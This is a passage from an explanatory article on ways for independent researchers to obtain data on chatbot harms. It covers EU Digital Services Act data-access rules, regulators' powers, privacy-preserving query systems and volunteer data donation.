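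The order of publication helped Meta too. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the feed, which they expected to show small effects. This made practical sense because those experiments were the quickest to analyse, but it meant the first headlines largely cleared Facebook. Meta's Nick Clegg presented the results as further evidence that the platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

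### A feed that changed during the experiment

The experiment with the chronological feed ran from late September to late December 2020. During that period, Facebook made the temporary changes to its news feed described earlier, which gave mainstream news more prominence after the election. In September 2024, *Science* published a criticism of the experiment by Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, who found that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the comparison group was using.

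Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the posts in Facebook's ordinary ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 9% in a chronological feed. The emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 7%. Researchers who run an experiment while the measures are in force will find that ranking reduces exposure to such sources by two percentage points, although in normal times it increases exposure by one.

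Random assignment still made the comparison fair for the weeks studied. But the result can't be assumed to describe Facebook's feed at other times, and the original paper did not account for the emergency measures. Companies change chatbots at least as often as feeds, so any outside study of a live chatbot would need a dated record of every change to the model, its system prompt and its safety filters.

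### Partnerships with AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give some outside researchers free or subsidised use of their models. Researchers can use this access to test how a model responds, but not to see what users write. They have gained access to users' data through individual collaborations, such as OpenAI's with the MIT Media Lab and Anthropic's with the University of Toronto.

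The MIT trial went further than Meta's election project in one respect, because the university researchers received the participants' conversations and could analyse the text themselves. They had no such access to the millions of ordinary conversations in the accompanying study of ChatGPT's logs. The users in that study had not agreed to take part in research, which is a good reason for caution, but without access outsiders have to trust the company's classifiers to measure how common harm is.

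None of these collaborations gives other researchers a right to the same data. A team that doubted the results could not require OpenAI to rerun the analysis with a different definition of dependence. Neither company has announced a program that lets outsiders design A/B tests on its live users, as the academics in Meta's project could within limits.

### How Article 40 works

In the EU, researchers can ask a regulator to make a company share data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been formally designated by the European Commission. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two kinds of access. Researchers who meet certain conditions can apply directly to a company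 for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, a national regulator must first vet them and their project.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for internal data, together with deadlines in the DSA itself:

1. The company publishes a catalogue of data that researchers might want. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can ask for things it omits.
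2. The researchers apply through an online portal. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
3. The regulator in the EU country where the company is established has 80 working days to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
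4. The regulator decides how the researchers will get the data. They might receive a copy, or they might have to work inside a secure computer system that does not let them take the data away.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would create serious risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
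6. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

The company has five working days to ask for mediation, which the two sides must begin within 20 working days and which can last up to 40. A contested request could therefore take nearly eight months even if everyone meets these deadlines and nobody goes to court.

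The regulation names A/B test results among the data researchers can request. Its explanatory notes say that commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify stricter security. Companies must also supply documentation such as lists of changes to their systems, which would have helped readers of the chronological-feed study.

However, Article 40 gives access to data and does not oblige a company to run a new experiment. Researchers worried about warmer chatbots could ask for the results of past tests on tone. If the company had recorded only retention, it could truthfully reply that it had no data on loneliness. The researchers might still learn something from how messages changed in each arm of a test, but they could not go back and survey the users.

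Researchers also have to guess what data exists. At a meeting in Paris in November 2026, reported in French by Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, the Commission's Victor Alamercery said that researchers had never before had access to internal data of this kind. The catalogues should help them find it, but Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports, from a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, that those published so far are highly superficial.

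### Does the law cover chatbots, and has anyone got the data?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot to come under the rules for services of this size, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties that come with the designation apply from January 2027.

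The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far it applies beyond search. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the day's news is plainly using a search engine, but someone who tells it about a divorce probably isn't, and conversations of the second kind matter much more for research on dependence. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which could support a narrower reading. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, OpenAI has grounds to contest a request for ordinary conversations.

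Researchers may also be able to get data from companies already subject to the rules. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that Google's latest risk assessment covers unhealthy relationships with chatbots and people's use of AI in connection with suicide. Under the Commission's regulation, a company's data catalogue should reflect newly identified risks, so researchers could reasonably ask Google what data led it to add these.

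As of mid-September 2026, no regulator had approved a request for internal data, according to Weller's talk. The portal had opened in late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), published the next day, quotes Alamercery as saying that nobody had yet obtained access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries of search results, but the group's own account describes only a request it had sent to the German regulator.

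One team applied for TikTok's data on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven requirements. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or that they were sufficiently independent of commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the rejection. Strict vetting makes sense for data this sensitive, but a small university department may struggle to produce the security certificates and legal assessments it requires.

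Researchers have had access to public data for longer, but companies have caused much of the delay in providing it. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. In late 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often produced partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Commission has also fined X. Even perfect compliance on public data would reveal little about chatbots, though, because few people publish their chats.

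The data a company supplies may be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics through an earlier partnership, Social Science One, had left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. In Paris, Alamercery recommended similar checks of internal data against transparency reports and court documents. Researchers who study chatbots have fewer published figures to use for such checks.

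### What regulators can demand

Regulators can require companies to answer questions, a power outside researchers lack. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test and monitor for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

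The answers could show whether the companies had measured harm in their A/B tests, but the public may wait a long time for them. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information, and it published its report in September 2024. The FTC must also leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of what it publishes, so outside researchers would have only its summary and could not reanalyse the data.

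US states have been quicker to legislate. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. It argues that voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm from social media, and that a lack of public data delayed any response. It therefore recommends that Virginia require transparency from chatbot companies now, while the scientific evidence is still developing.

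How much anyone learns from such laws depends on their details. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. But suppose that 1,000 users are in crisis, and a company improves its software to recognise 90% of them instead of 50%. Its referrals will rise from 500 to 900, which a newspaper could easily present as an 80% increase in suicidal users. To interpret the count, readers would need the number of users, the software's error rates, and preferably a comparison between randomly assigned versions of the chatbot.

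The EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, whether or not the DSA covers their chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code for complying with the Act includes harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties, demand documents, and test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. However, the reports go mainly to officials, and the tests examine the model rather than follow the people who use it.

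Under the DSA, by contrast, large platforms must publish their risk assessments and pay for independent audits. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rejected the site's reasons for not verifying users' ages and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. OpenAI will face audits too, at least of ChatGPT's search function.

### Sending the question to the data

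Researchers do not always need to see individual records. The Center for Humane Technology suggests that AI companies could build a system like Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their own patient records and share only the answers to specific questions.

Each organisation first converts its records to a common format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same everywhere. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to all of the organisations. Each one runs the program on its own computers, checks the output and returns the totals, which the centre combines.

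Sentinel's pilot version showed that a query system can give researchers quick access to data on many people, but that they still need a fair comparison. After dabigatran, a blood thinner, was approved in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding among people taking it. Those reports alone could not show whether bleeding was unusually common, much as lawsuits and news stories cannot show how often chatbots harm people. The pilot found that new users of dabigatran bled less often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative, but the analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older Americans did adjust for them, and found that dabigatran caused more major bleeding than warfarin in the stomach and intestines, though less in the brain.

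A chatbot company could supply a better comparison, because it already assigns users at random. Researchers might ask how many of the adults assigned to the warm tone in March, and how many of those assigned to the old tone, showed signs of suicidal planning in the fourth week. The company would need to report only those two counts and the size of each arm. To give comparable answers, companies would have to agree on what counts as an active user and use the same classifier, with published error rates. The Center for Humane Technology would also like to know which features users had switched on, and to link their chats to measures such as loneliness, which would require a survey.

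Totals can still reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many users in a small town discussed suicide last month, and then asks the same question while excluding anyone born on a particular date. If the answers are 41 and 40, and only one user in the town was born on that date, the researcher knows that this person discussed suicide. Refusing to answer questions about fewer than 20 people would not prevent this, because both groups are larger than that.

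A method called differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to every answer. For a count in which each person appears at most once, a standard choice is:

reported count = true count + random noise, with a standard deviation of √2/ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any particular answer by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. In a test arm of 12 million people, OpenAI's estimates imply that about 18,000 would show heightened attachment in a given week, so an error of 14 hardly matters. For a harm that affects 20 people, the same error would make the answer useless. Privacy losses also add up across questions. A hundred such questions about the same people bring the total ε to 10, which guarantees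 very little privacy, so someone has to limit the number of questions.

OpenAI has used a limited system of this kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study with the Harvard economist David Deming, examined users' occupations inside a secure "clean room" that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. This shows that the technology is practical, although OpenAI decided who could ask questions and what they could ask.

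An AI company would be harder to trust than the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel, because it would be answering questions about its own product. The hospitals and insurers do not make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide side effects. An independent auditor could test the company's honesty by creating a few thousand accounts, sending scripted messages about suicide from them without telling the company which accounts they are, and checking whether the right number appears in the company's counts. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company ran the program the researchers sent.

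The EU is building a much larger system for health records on similar principles. Researchers will analyse the data where it is held, and officials will check the results before they leave the system. Alliancy reports that the first categories of data will become available in 2029. Marie Zins, of France's data protection authority, warned that the best-funded research teams may benefit most, since data holders can charge for the work of providing the data.

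### Volunteers who bring their own data

People can also give researchers their data without the company's help. The Center for Humane Technology's model for this is UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere in the world use the data. In a chatbot equivalent, volunteers would share their conversations (ChatGPT users can already download theirs), answer regular questionnaires and perhaps allow access to their medical records.

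UK Biobank also shows how unrepresentative volunteers can be. Only about 5.5% of the people it invited joined. In 2017 Anna Fry and colleagues found that participants in their early seventies were dying at roughly half the rate of other people their age. Researchers can still use such a group to study many causes of disease, but its death rate would badly underestimate the nation's.

With donated chats, the bias could run in either direction. Someone who feels ashamed of a romance with a chatbot may not donate, while someone who believes a chatbot ruined their marriage may be eager to. Enrolling people before anything goes wrong would help. The nineteen logs of delusional conversations described earlier came from people who already knew how things had turned out. If half a million ordinary users signed up in advance, OpenAI's figures suggest that about 750 of them would show signs of suicidal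 planning in a given week, and researchers could compare the chatbot replies those users received with the replies other users received. If the project received messages as they were written, researchers would also have to decide when to intervene.

Someone who donates a year of chats to researchers may reveal private facts about people who have not consented, such as a sister's abortion or a colleague's drinking. Removing names is not enough to make long chat histories anonymous. The safest arrangement would probably be to keep donated chats in a secure system, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows for company data, and let researchers take away only their results.

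### Changing what volunteers see

Donated records cannot show what would have happened with a different chatbot, but researchers can test this with browser tools that change a product on the user's own computer. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used such a tool on X in an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension. For about ten days, a language model scored the posts in each person's feed for hostility towards the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved high-scoring posts down the feed for some people and up for others.

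Those who saw less of this material became about two points warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more became about two points colder. X did not have to cooperate or approve the results. The researchers could also design and test their own ranking, which Meta had not allowed in the election project.

An extension could do something similar with a chatbot by passing each reply through a second model that removes the flattery before the user reads it. But the chatbot's copy of the conversation would still contain the original reply, and it would carry on as if the user had read it. If it had praised a plan to quit a job and the user saw only a neutral reply, its next message might refer to praise that the user never received. The extension would have to correct the chatbot's copy too. Editing also takes time, and delay alone can shorten conversations,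 as it did at Chai, so people in the comparison group should wait equally long for their unedited replies. Most browser extensions don't work inside phone apps, which would exclude people who chat mainly on their phones.

Companies can block tools that researchers use to collect data from consenting users. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, although the volunteers had installed the extension themselves. A law protecting research that users have consented to would place little burden on companies and would prevent them from choosing who scrutinizes them.

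Sample size would still limit outside researchers. Even if half a million people installed a tool and researchers split them into two equal groups, the smallest relative rise the experiment could detect in the share of people with signs of suicidal planning would be about a fifth. This assumes that 0.15% of people show such signs each week and that the software identifies them without error. The trial would be far larger than any yet run on chatbots with volunteers, but a company could match its size with 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

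### Company records or donated chats?

The Center for Humane Technology proposes pursuing both a shared query system run by the companies and large-scale data donation by users. It considers company data better because it covers enormous numbers of real users of the latest models, but doubts that the companies will provide it. Donation is feasible without the companies, but will always suffer from selection bias.

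It is less clear which proposal better protects privacy. A query system releases only totals, but it lets researchers study people who never agreed to it. Donors do agree, but they hand over far more intimate material. People who object to being studied without consent will prefer donation, while those who worry mostly about leaks may prefer queries. A commenter on the Center's post pointed out that neither proposal deals well with children, and suggested working with schools, where researchers could ask parents for permission and include pupils who do not use chatbots.

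Donated data and company totals are most useful together, because researchers can use the totals to see how donors differ from other users. Suppose that heavy users make up 5% of donors but only 1% of all users, and that 4% of the heavy users who donate and 0.4% of other donors show signs of distress. The overall rate among donors is then 0.58%. If researchers know the true share of heavy users, they can reweight the two groups and get 0.44%, which is right if the donors in each group are typical of it. The estimate will still be too low if distressed people are less willing to donate than others who chat as much. For this correction, the company has to disclose only the share of its users who are heavy users, which reveals nothing about any individual and which a regulator could easily require.
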